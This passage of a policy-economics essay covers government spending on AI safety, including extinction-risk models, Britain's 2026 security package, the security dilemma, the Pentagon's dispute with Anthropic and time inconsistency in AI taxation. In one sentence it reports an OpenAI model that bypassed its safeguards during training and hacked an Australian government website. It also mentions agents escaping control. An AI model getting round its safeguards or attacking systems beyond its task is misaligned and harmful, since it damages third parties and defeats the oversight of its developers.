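In a set of slides, Jones calls spending $100 billion a year "straightforward to justify". If each researcher cost $1 million a year, including computing power, that sum would employ 100,000 researchers. If only 10,000 people were qualified, employers would compete for them, and much of the money would go to higher salaries for the same work. Jones's formula doesn't account for a limited supply of qualified people. Under the formula, recommended annual spending is slightly higher when the danger is five years away instead of ten, although that leaves less time to train researchers.

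A government can avoid part of this problem by paying for things other than researchers, such as secure data centres, independent testing and computing power. AI agents can also do some of the research. But people still have to decide what the agents should study and whether to trust the results, and experienced researchers are best able to do that. A budget that rises steadily over several years would probably achieve more than the same total spent at once.

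### The benefits lost by waiting

Training more researchers doesn't have to delay AI, but other ways of reducing the risk do delay it. Gans says the only known method is to slow AI's improvement dramatically, and Lashkari notes that most proposed safety measures would affect AI development. The case for those measures has to include what people lose by waiting longer for better medicine and higher incomes.

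The earlier paper *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) models how much risk those benefits justify. It assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for each year of use. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If each doubling of income adds the same satisfaction however rich people already are, society should use AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, as many economists assume, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year, society should not use AI at all in either case.

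Longer lives raise the acceptable risk more than higher incomes do, because a rich person gains little from a fourth television but a lot from an extra decade of life. In a second version, people face the risk only once, when they adopt AI. Assuming that extra consumption quickly loses its appeal, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% if AI brings only faster growth and 29% if it also halves the death rate.

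These limits are compatible with heavy spending on safety. A society that would accept a 29% risk to have AI would be better off with a 20% risk, and would pay for the reduction. The model also includes only two options: using AI or never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* adds the option of a pause for safety work, as well as economic growth from sources other than AI. In the extended model, this growth weakens the case for accepting high risks.

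Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the strongest claims about the harm of delaying superintelligence, counting only people alive now. He assumes they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could extend this to 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

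When Bostrom's model assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, some delay often becomes worthwhile, usually less than ten years. The best delay is longest when safety research makes slow but useful progress. Waiting gains little if the research makes almost no progress, and a short wait is enough if progress is very fast. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* object that a sum of life-years leaves out much of what people value, such as their children's lives and the survival of the world.

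Delaying AI could lead to many preventable deaths. By Bostrom's count, about 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population each year. As a rough calculation, suppose AI could end all those deaths as soon as it arrived. A one-year delay would then save lives on balance only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. The real threshold is lower, because new medicines would take time to reach people and would not prevent every death. Even so, a government considering a long pause needs evidence that safety researchers would use the time well.

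### Why a good case may not move a budget

Asteroid defence shows what governments pay to prevent a catastrophe when the public supports the work and the technology exists. In 2022 NASA changed the path of an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it, and in a 2023 survey only 9% of Americans thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk to its population by about 1 in 83,000. That implies a value of about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. The estimate relies on rough guesses about how much the programme has reduced the risk, but they would have to be very wrong to explain a tenfold difference.

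One reason for the gap is that the benefits are spread thinly. Spending $34 billion a year on AI safety would cost each American about $100 a year and lower a risk that nobody can feel. As Shulman and Thornley point out, someone who campaigns for the spending gives up a lot of time but gets the same small share of the benefit as everyone else. Opponents can have much more at stake. For example, Jones suggests funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which a chip company would notice immediately.

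Voters also cannot see when spending has prevented a catastrophe. If the risk over ten years is 1%, a government that spends nothing will look right 99 times out of 100. The costs appear in this year's budget, while most of the benefit comes after the next election. Chevalier adds that the public can hardly judge whether politicians are spending enough when experts disagree about the odds.

US law does little to correct this. Presidents since Ronald Reagan have required agencies to compare costs and benefits before they issue a major regulation, and courts have struck down rules when agencies ignored the comparison. But Congress has no similar duty to fund programmes whose benefits exceed their costs. Still, governments do sometimes act on distant risks. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends between 0.6% and 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, though climate trends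 are easier to predict than AI trends.

Other countries can also benefit without paying. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumptions, a country of 10 million people would gain about $20 billion from the $400 billion programme. It would never pay for the programme alone, and it would receive the same $20 billion if the United States paid. Covid-19 was different, because a government could give vaccines to its own citizens first. Chevalier finds that Europe spends about half as much per person on the asteroid threat as the United States does, and that other countries spend almost nothing.

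Countries can reduce this problem by sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley note that a $1 trillion programme too expensive for the United States alone could be worthwhile for a group of countries. Europe, for example, has sent its own spacecraft to study the asteroid that NASA hit. Such cooperation is harder for AI because countries can profit from adding to the danger. Chevalier warns that if rich countries slowed their labs, poorer countries with more to gain from fast growth might speed up their own.

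## Why national security favours some protective capabilities over others

Governments find it easier to pay for protection when their own citizens receive most of the benefit. In October 2026, Britain announced more than £400 million for protective capabilities and described it as security spending. Most of it will go to defence against hackers and diseases. Alignment research, which tries to make AI models reliably pursue the goals their developers intend, gets much less public money, even though a failure of alignment could harm people in every country.

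### What governments hope to gain

A government's simplest motive is to protect its own country. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that helps organisations defend against hackers, received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its latest review year, and 80 of the attacks were nationally significant, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that on 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Thirty-two British government services went down for a time, according to LBC's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*. A minister who pays for faster repair of such flaws can expect British hospitals and tax offices to be among the first to benefit.

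A government may also buy a capability that it would prefer nobody had, because a rival might otherwise be the only one to have it. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was on the horizon, and other armed forces plan on the same assumption. The British Budget that funded AI security also gave the army £400 million for drone technology (Professional Security, 2026). The UK director of MyDefence, a counter-drone company, welcomed the money and argued that troops also need AI that can analyse unfamiliar radio signals, because adversaries keep changing theirs. MyDefence sells such equipment and has an interest in making this argument, but the reasoning is typical of military budgets.

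The third motive is to learn what private models can do without relying on the companies that sell them. A developer knows more about its model than any official does, and has reason to describe it favourably. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore tests the most powerful models itself, often before release. In the *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), the minister said that AISI had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. He added that the government has classified threat intelligence that no company can replicate. Officials can combine that intelligence with test results to judge which of a model's abilities an enemy is likely to use.

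Britain can pay for skilled testers, but it depends on a foreign government and a few foreign companies for access to the models they test. The Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using the newest American models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By 12 October 2026, AISI had resumed its tests, including those of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called dependence on technology developed abroad a question of national security and of democratic power, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

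### The British package, item by item

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) set out the package on 24 October, four days before the Budget. The table lists the package's security items and a unit that appeared only in the Budget.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165 million | £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures |
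| AI Security Institute | £120 million extra | Testing models, research and technical standards |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Using AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| National Cyber Shield | £60 million | Defending networks with AI agents, including a £25 million fund for British suppliers |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Investigating and responding to incidents caused by rogue AI agents |

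The Treasury's four security items add up to £415 million, two-thirds of the £621 million for items with a fixed price in its announcement. The rest includes investment in British AI companies, research contracts, training in chip design and help for local councils. The agentic security unit would add £40 million, raising the security total to £455 million. That £40 million is less certain than the other figures because it comes from Professional Security's account of the Budget and is missing from the Treasury's earlier announcement.

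Published totals differ because they include different items. After the Budget, *Budget Bytes* (2026), from techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, counted more than £700 million. That total included a £60 million fund for AI projects across government and £80 million for research contracts, for which the Treasury had announced £60 million. Its security total was still about £415 million. Professional Security also mentions £154 million for cyber defences. That sum probably includes the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding the two figures would count the same money twice.

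The increase for AISI is large compared with its existing budget. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) had budgeted £66 million for the institute in 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years. The Treasury did not say what period the additional £120 million covers. If AISI spends it over the three financial years from April 2027, its annual budget will rise by two-thirds, to £100 million. The Cyber Shield's £60 million pays only for the first phase of a five-year programme, in which the NCSC supplies the core platform and data and companies build the defensive tools.

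The biosecurity lab also has up to £200 million in support from AI companies. According to the government's plan, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in credits, along with access and technical help. Credits are worth less to the lab than cash because it can't use them to hire a virologist or buy a freezer. They may also cost the companies less than their stated value. If a company charges customers twice what it costs to run a model, £100 million of credits costs it £50 million, unless a shortage of chips forces it to turn away paying customers. The companies also gain scientists who build their work around the donated models.

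The package is small compared with spending on defence or in the AI industry. CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* compared it with Anthropic's operating expenses, which exceeded $12 billion last year. In its June 2025 spending review, the UK government raised the intelligence agencies' budget by £600 million in real terms over the review period and planned to spend 2.6% of GDP on defence from 2027. If GDP is about £3 trillion, that is £78 billion a year. The Treasury's £415 million for AI security is about 0.5% of that.

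### Why defence against hackers and diseases fits the budget better

Officials can count the results of cyber defence. A government monitoring service cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Narayan, and a series of internal events using AI found more than 400 flaws in public computer systems, which staff then repaired. ITPro put the total from two pilot schemes at more than 1,000. These counts don't measure how much harm the repairs prevented, since many of the flaws might never have attracted an attacker, but they give a minister something to report to the Treasury, and alignment researchers have no similar number to offer.

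Both kinds of defence would also be useful if AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected, so a finance minister who doubts that AI will help terrorists can still approve the spending. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, and mentions recent cases of Ebola, Marburg virus and Andes virus. A system that detects a new disease early helps in all of these situations. Similarly, most successful cyberattacks still rely on known flaws, weak passwords or tricking staff, according to techUK's report on the NCSC's review.

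Much of the benefit of cyber defences also stays in the country that funds them. Suppose Britain can spend £100 million on cyber defences that prevent £150 million of damage to British organisations, or on alignment research that prevents £2 billion of damage worldwide. Britain produces about 3% of the world's output. If it also receives 3% of the benefit, the alignment research is worth £60 million to Britain, which is less than it costs. A government that counts only benefits to its own country will choose the cyber defences, although the research would prevent over 13 times as much damage.

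Britain also can't put most alignment research into practice by itself. American and Chinese companies lead in developing the most powerful models, and even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to an American company. A British method for preventing hidden faults reduces the danger only if those companies adopt it. By contrast, the NCSC can start repairing government computers without asking anyone abroad.

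Sharing the cost of research can make it worthwhile for Britain on national grounds alone. If partners paid half of the £100 million in the example, Britain would pay £50 million for a benefit worth £60 million. AISI shares costs through the Alignment Project, an international fund of more than £27 million that awarded 60 grants in its first round. Its contributors include the Canadian government, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the charity Schmidt Sciences. The whole fund is only about a fifteenth of the Treasury's £415 million, but the gap in public spending may be smaller than this suggests, because some of AISI's extra £120 million could also go to alignment.

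Describing AISI's work as security has helped the institute keep its funding, but has also changed the emphasis of the work. DSIT's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work would not change. A month later, DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* offered grants of up to £200,000 for subjects that included human oversight of autonomous AI. Research close to alignment was therefore still eligible for funding after the name change, but the fund had only £5 million, a fifth of what British suppliers of cyber defences can now apply for through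 the Cyber Shield.

Recent accidents have made alignment look more like an ordinary security problem. In September 2026, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. The agentic security unit will respond to these incidents. Britain plans to spend £40 million on it, more than an international coalition has raised for the Alignment Project, which funds research that might prevent such incidents. Funding a response unit is sensible when nobody knows whether the research will succeed, but the unit is of little use against a failure too fast or too large to contain.

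Spending money also lets a government avoid confronting AI developers. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the government's October pledges contained no new regulatory powers or obligations on AI developers. Even the proposed duty to report incidents might apply only to operators of essential services, who would be the victims of those incidents. A government that relies on developers for access and model credits may be reluctant to impose duties on them, though it could also be waiting for better evidence about which duties would work.

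### Budgets in the United States, Europe and China

The US government tests advanced models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of its standards agency. Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, which ended in September. For the same year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, over 1,300 times as much.

That ratio exaggerates the difference in priorities. The Pentagon's figure was a request, and much of it was for drones, ships and other vehicles rather than AI models. It also included no separate total for testing those systems' safety. The civilian centre can draw on staff and equipment elsewhere in government. Comparing the testing bodies is more informative. AISI's regular £60 million is worth about $80 million, eight times the American centre's maximum. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid,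 2026) describes AISI as the best-funded government agency focused on regularly evaluating the most advanced models.

The European Union has less basis for funding AI work as a security matter, because its treaties leave national security to the member states. Its AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The European Commission therefore pays for testing mainly as a market regulator. In 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with assessing AI risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of human control. The European Defence Fund spends roughly €1 billion a year on joint military research, only part of which involves AI. Neither figure includes what France, Germany or other members spend themselves.

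China's official defence budget for 2025 was about 1.78 trillion yuan, but the government does not publish how much goes to AI. In September 2025, a national standards committee published the second version of China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which lists loss of human control among the risks. The document is good evidence that Chinese officials take this danger seriously, but it does not show how much they spend on it. Ranking the four by AI safety spending would mean comparing a British testing institute with an American spending limit, a European contract and a Chinese policy document.

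### When one country's defence alarms another

A country that has no plan to attack can still make a rival feel less safe by improving its defences. The rival responds by arming itself, and both may end up in more danger. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that it is worst when attack is easier than defence and others cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

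Missile defence is the classic example of a protective capability that can also make attacking safer. A shield that could stop most enemy missiles would let its owner strike first with less fear of retaliation. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting such shields, because each expected the other to answer a better shield with more missiles.

Tools that find software flaws raise the same difficulty. Suppose two rival countries use the same software, which contains 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and one buys an AI tool that finds 300. If the buyer publishes the repairs, both countries can reduce their flaws to 700. If it secretly repairs only its own systems, it can also use the 300 flaws to break into the rival's. The rival sees the same new centre for finding flaws in both cases, and the cautious response is to build a similar tool and keep some of its own discoveries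 secret.

A government that promptly publishes repairs for security flaws gives a credible sign of defensive intent, because it reveals flaws it could have kept secret and used in attacks. A government that announces peaceful aims but publishes nothing gives up no advantage, so a rival has little reason to believe it. The sign is imperfect, since a government could publish repairs for 250 flaws and keep the 50 most useful ones secret.

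Biological defences vary more in how much they alarm other countries. Monitoring waste water for new diseases threatens nobody, and a country that shares the results helps its neighbours prepare. A secret vaccine is more alarming, because a country that could protect its own population would have less to fear from releasing the disease. The planned British lab will be an independent non-profit with international partners, so it is less likely to cause this alarm than a classified programme. It would lose that advantage if most of its research became secret.

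Rivals can both gain from sharing safety knowledge that prevents accidents without making the other side's weapons more effective. In the early 1960s, American officials spoke publicly about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly because they hoped the Soviet Union would install its own. The United States was safer if a rogue Soviet officer could not launch a missile. By the same logic, an American government should want Chinese labs to know how to detect an AI agent that is trying to escape control.

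Some alignment methods are harder to share because they also make a model more useful. A technique that makes an AI agent follow orders more reliably reduces accidents, but it may also let a rival's army trust the agent with more tasks. Procedures for shutting down a runaway agent are safer to share than training methods that improve its performance. The intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand took a similar approach in joint guidance on AI agents. *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the guidance recommends introducing agents gradually, monitoring them closely and keeping humans in charge. The five allies published the guidance, so rivals can follow it too.

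Verification tools help when both sides would accept a limit but neither trusts the other to keep it. Such a tool might confirm that a data centre is not training a model above an agreed size, without revealing the centre's other work. As in a race between labs, quick detection of cheating may be enough to hold an agreement together, though some agreements also need penalties. Narayan suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop verification technology. A country without a leading AI developer may want to invest in this because both superpowers might trust its equipment more than each other's.

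### Is AI safety a global public good?

The benefits of a global public good reach every country, so each government is tempted to let other governments pay for it. Some protective capabilities fit this description much better than others.

Much depends on how countries' efforts combine. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished between goods for which the best single effort determines the result, such as a vaccine formula, and goods for which the weakest effort does, such as a sea wall around an island, which lets in water at its lowest point. The table applies this distinction to AI.

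| Protective work | Who benefits | What determines the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A published method for finding hidden faults in models | Every developer that adopts it | The best discovery, wherever it happens |
| Keeping dangerous models under control | Everyone | Largely the least careful developer |
| Surveillance for new diseases | The country that pays, then others it warns | The number of countries that take part |
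| Repairing a government's own computers | Mainly that country | That country's own effort |

One rich country or a joint fund could pay to develop a method that the whole world can use once it is published, and the Alignment Project is a small attempt to do this. Money is less effective when the danger depends on the least careful developer. If nine labs contain their models and the tenth does not, another £100 million for the nine may achieve little. Countries then need to help the tenth lab or impose rules on it, which requires enforcement as much as funding.

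Governments can also exclude others from safety work that they could have shared. When the Trump administration blocked foreign testers, it made information about the risks of American models more like a national asset. Cyber defence, by contrast, sometimes benefits the whole world unintentionally. Repairing a flaw in PHP protects every website that installs the repair, in any country, regardless of who paid to find the flaw.

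Reports of attacks are a public good on a smaller scale. A bank that reports a new kind of attack warns other banks, but it risks embarrassment and gets little in return. In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how to get critical industries to report AI-powered cyberattacks, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). The US law that supports sharing information about cyber threats was due to expire the following month.

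The theory predicts that a middle-sized country would spend almost nothing on safety research that benefits the whole world. Britain spends more, and gets some private benefits in return. Reid describes its strategy as an attempt to stay relevant as an "honest broker" while lagging behind the United States and China in building models. techUK values AISI as a source of technical expertise and international influence. These benefits make testing worth more to Britain than its share of the reduction in risk alone. They also give Britain more reason to fund visible work by a British institution than an equally useful grant to a foreign university.

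The claim that AI safety is a global public good is therefore a sound argument for jointly funding published research. But it poorly describes most of the October package, which buys protection that Britain would want even if no other country benefited. How much all governments together should spend depends on the estimates of risk and effectiveness discussed earlier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

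National security can also lead a government to oppose a protective measure. Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models to the US military, asked the Pentagon to promise not to use them for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. Officials normally use this label for suppliers that might let an enemy spy on or sabotage military systems. Other defence contractors may then have to stop using the company's products in their military work.

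The government holds that the law and elected officials should determine how the armed forces use a tool, and that a contractor should have no veto. It also argued in court that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A commander who relies on a model during an operation has good reason to worry if the supplier can change how it behaves. Britain's AI minister has a similar concern about foreign technology, although his government has responded with testing and investment at home.

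Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough to control weapons without human supervision, that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale existing law does not adequately restrain, and that the government was punishing it for expressing these views. The strongest point in its favour is that the Pentagon could have bought a different model. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's conditions can usually decline the contract, and the designation went much further than that.

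Courts have ruled differently on two parallel designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which rests on a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

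The case raises the expected cost to other developers of asking for limits. Suppose a military contract would earn a lab $50 million, and a designation would cost it $500 million in other business. If asking for limits carries a 10% chance of designation, the expected loss is as large as the contract. A lab could avoid that loss by not asking for limits, or by not selling to the military. The Pentagon would then have suppliers that are less willing to point out when a model is unsafe for a task, or fewer suppliers.

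## Government promises not to overtax or overregulate later

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company had built the models the military was using. Any lab that spends heavily before it earns a return faces a similar worry about taxes and regulation, because it must guess how a government will treat it after the money is spent. A government that wants the investment can promise to keep taxes and regulation moderate, but even an honest promise may convince no one, since the government will have a reason to break it once the lab has invested.

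### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

Government promises not to overtax or overregulate later face the problem of time inconsistency. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the standard account, and the background paper for their Nobel Prize (2004) uses tax rates and monetary policy as examples. A policy is consistent if the government's choice in each period is the best one given what people have already done, and if it will make its later choices in the same way. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan at the start but fails this test later.

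Suppose a country is better off if nobody builds houses on a flood plain. If people believed the government would never build dams and levees there, they would live elsewhere. But once the houses exist, protecting them is worth the cost. People foresee this and build on the flood plain, and the government then pays for the dams and levees.

Patents raise the same problem in a form closer to AI. A patent encourages invention by letting the inventor charge a high price for some years, but once the invention exists, the public gains most if everyone can copy it immediately. This tempts the government to withdraw the protection it promised. The temptation is even stronger with a safety method, because a lab without it endangers outsiders. If one lab found a reliable way to detect hidden faults, a responsible government would want every other lab to have it free of charge.

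A simplified version of Kydland and Prescott's two-period model shows where the plans diverge. Let x be the amount people invest today, t the tax the government sets tomorrow, and S the benefit to society. A government that could bind itself would choose t so that

∂S/∂t + (∂S/∂x) × (dx/dt) = 0

The second term counts how the expected tax changes investment. By tomorrow the investment has already happened, so the government ignores that term and chooses the tax at which ∂S/∂t = 0. The two taxes are the same only if investors don't respond to the tax or if their response makes no difference to society.

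Suppose a safety tool costs 100 to build and earns 160. The government promises to tax the revenue at 20%. Once the tool exists, the government would rather collect 50% and spend the money on hospitals.

| What happens | Investor keeps | Investor's profit | Tax collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor builds and the tax is 20% | 128 | 28 | 32 |
| Investor builds and the tax is 50% | 80 | −20 | 80 |
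| Investor expects 50% and does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investor who foresees the higher tax does not build the tool. The government loses the 32 it would have collected, and the public goes without the tool. The investor would have accepted any tax up to 37.5%, so both sides could have gained from a binding promise to keep the tax within that limit.

Kydland and Prescott stress that this problem can arise even if the government correctly weighs every future effect of its decision. Nothing makes future officials consider how people's expectations of their decisions affect investment today.

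In the example, the government learns nothing new between making the promise and imposing the tax. A government that changes its mind because of new information has a different problem. If the tool turned out to leak hospital records, officials might restrict it, and a sensible plan would have allowed for that from the start.

Time inconsistency also differs from ordinary uncertainty about policy. An investor who thinks a 10% tax and a 30% tax are equally likely expects to keep 128 on average, and will build if only the average matters. Time inconsistency deters investment when investors can predict what the government will do. In practice they are rarely sure, and the investor in the example would still build if the chance of the 50% tax were below about 58%.

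A government's reputation can make its promise believable. Suppose a new tool is developed every year, and investors never trust a government again after it breaks its word. The government can collect 32 every year by keeping its promise, or 80 once by breaking it. Keeping the promise is better if the government values next year's revenue at least 60% as much as this year's. A politician facing an election may value it less. Reputation also offers little protection when one company's profits are far larger than anything the government expects to tax later.

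### What a government can take from a successful lab

The hold-up problem described earlier between an AI provider and its customers can also arise between a lab and its government. Before a company builds a data centre, it can make countries compete for the investment. Afterwards it cannot move the building, power lines and cooling system elsewhere, so its bargaining position is weaker.

Bostrom (2025) argues in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI companies may be more exposed to later overtaxation and overregulation than arms manufacturers. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and spreading factories across politically important districts. An AGI company would employ few people relative to its value and could make enormous profits, and voters might blame it for unemployment.

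The government could take most of the company's value without nationalising it. Bostrom points out that the US Defense Production Act already lets the government put its own orders first and, in extreme cases, control their prices. If a price limit cut the safety tool's revenue from 160 to 80, the investor would lose as much as under the 50% tax.

U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a more direct approach. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require any AI company with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI to issue enough new shares to give the government half the company. A public commission would vote those shares and give board seats to representatives who could favour worker welfare and public safety over profit. The Senate sent the bill to its finance committee on 18 June 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026).

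A single surprise levy on existing shares would not discourage later investment if everyone believed the government would never repeat it. Sanders's bill would also require the company to give the government a matching share whenever it issued a new one. Suppose the company sells new shares to raise the 100 for the safety tool. Private shareholders put in the full 100 but get only half of the 160 the tool earns, so they lose 20. If the company instead uses its own cash, the government in effect bears half the cost too, and private shareholders gain 30. The bill would therefore do the most harm to young labs that depend on outside money.

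Fear of such measures has not visibly stopped investment. Anthropic was spending more than $5 billion a quarter on computing when Sanders introduced the bill, though it would have planned much of that earlier. The spending suggests that investors think confiscation is unlikely, but it could still be very harmful if they came to expect it.

### Why the effect on safety could go either way

Fear of seizure discourages every investment that takes years to pay off, including larger data centres and more powerful models, so it could slow the race to AGI. But less investment overall does not reliably make AI safer, as Jensen and colleagues' model of computing costs showed. The fear also affects which projects a lab funds. A lab that expects to lose its profits in five years will prefer a product that pays off within two, and research on hidden faults rarely pays off that quickly.

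Expected safety rules can instead encourage investment. Suppose a method for finding hidden faults costs a lab 100 and customers will pay nothing extra for it. If a later rule required such a method, a lab without one would lose sales worth 150. The lab invests now if it thinks the rule is more than two-thirds likely. If it also expects a 50% tax on revenue, those sales are worth only 75 to it, so it won't invest even if it is certain the rule will come.

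A government that wants early safety work should make future safety rules predictable and keep future taxes moderate. A general promise of light regulation could backfire by leading labs to think they don't need to prepare. Unpredictable rules are no better, because a lab gains nothing by passing a safety test if it expects officials to ban its model regardless.

### Should labs invest before public opinion turns?

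The case for acting early is that a public backlash would bring strict rules, and labs with working safety methods would cope best. Labs that act early could also hire researchers before every competitor wants them. In *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment* (2025), Philip Fox of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank, predicted that a major "wake-up moment" was likely within one to three years. It might follow an accident, heavy job losses or an unforeseen event.

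Fox notes that companies can prepare differently, by making themselves hard to regulate while the public pays little attention. They can get other businesses to depend on them, work closely with the armed forces, or automate their research so that progress becomes difficult to stop. If they succeed, the danger shifts from overregulation to governments being too weak to regulate at all.

Suppose a lab sees a 60% chance of a backlash that would cost it 300, and has 100 to spend on preparing for it. If it spends the money on making itself indispensable, its loss in a backlash falls to 100, which saves it 120 on average. If it spends the money on alignment and lawmakers punish all labs alike, its loss might fall only to 250, which saves it 30 on average. But if the law spares labs that pass a demanding safety test, the loss might fall to 50. Alignment would then save it 150 on average and be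 the better choice.

The argument for early investment therefore works only if lawmakers will distinguish careful labs from careless ones. The tax bills of 2026 give little sign that they will. Sanders's bill would take half of a company's shares whatever its safety record, and the main proposal in the House of Representatives ties its tax rate to unemployment. A lab with perfectly safe models could still owe the full amount because those models had replaced so many workers.

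Fox wants governments to pay for alignment research now, through an international fund. He estimates that 11 countries could raise worldwide spending on alignment almost tenfold by contributing 1% of their research budgets. His figure of less than $400 million a year for existing spending now looks too low, since Anthropic's safety computing alone appears to cost about twice that. Even if his estimate is wrong, grants have the advantage that researchers get the money now and do not have to trust a promise about future taxes.

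A tax credit for safety research works better if labs trust the government not to raise it later. Kydland and Prescott note that the effect of raising an investment tax credit depends on the credit people expect in later years. If a lab can claim 25% this year but expects 40% next year, waiting lowers the after-credit cost of a $100 million project from $75 million to $60 million. A government that keeps raising the credit could delay the research it wants.

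### Sharing the winnings in advance

Companies can reduce governments' temptation to seize their profits by giving the public a claim on them early. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI companies sign a binding commitment to donate part of any extremely large profits. The share rises as a company's profit grows relative to world economic output. In the paper's example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

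| Part of profit, as a share of world output | Share the company donates | Owed on a $5 trillion profit |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The company would owe $488 billion, or just under 10% of its profit. Signing costs little today because such a profit is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million for a company with a 1% chance of earning that profit every year from 2060. Their stated discount rate of 10% a year gives about $1.1 billion, which is still small for a leading lab.

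The low cost also means the clause would do nothing for a long time. If world output is about $120 trillion a year, a company owes nothing until its annual profit passes $120 billion. At a profit of $1.2 trillion, it would owe only about $11 billion. Above that it would owe at least 20 cents of each extra dollar, so its incentive to escape the agreement would grow just as the donations became large. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about loopholes and creative accounting, and say the clause alone cannot stop a company that deliberately breaks the agreement.

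More importantly, the clause binds the company, not the government. The drafters could excuse a company from donating if its taxes and donations together passed some limit. In the example, this exemption would save the company at most $488 billion. If the government took half of the $5 trillion profit, the company would still be far worse off than it had expected. The clause helps mainly by weakening the political case for seizure, since voters would already be due a share. The donations could also reach people in other countries, which most taxes do not.

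Under Bostrom's proposal for open global investment, private companies would develop AGI and sell shares widely, including to foreign governments and their citizens. The host government would pledge, ideally in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the companies or impose confiscatory taxes. Influential people at home would own shares and so have a personal reason to oppose seizure. Companies would also place some data centres abroad, where their own government could not easily take them.

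Each protection has a drawback. If data centres are spread across five countries, no single government can control them all, but they are exposed to five governments instead of one. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries digital keys, so that American data centres would shut down if too many of those countries objected to a seizure. A US administration that would not let foreign institutes test the newest models is unlikely to accept this arrangement.

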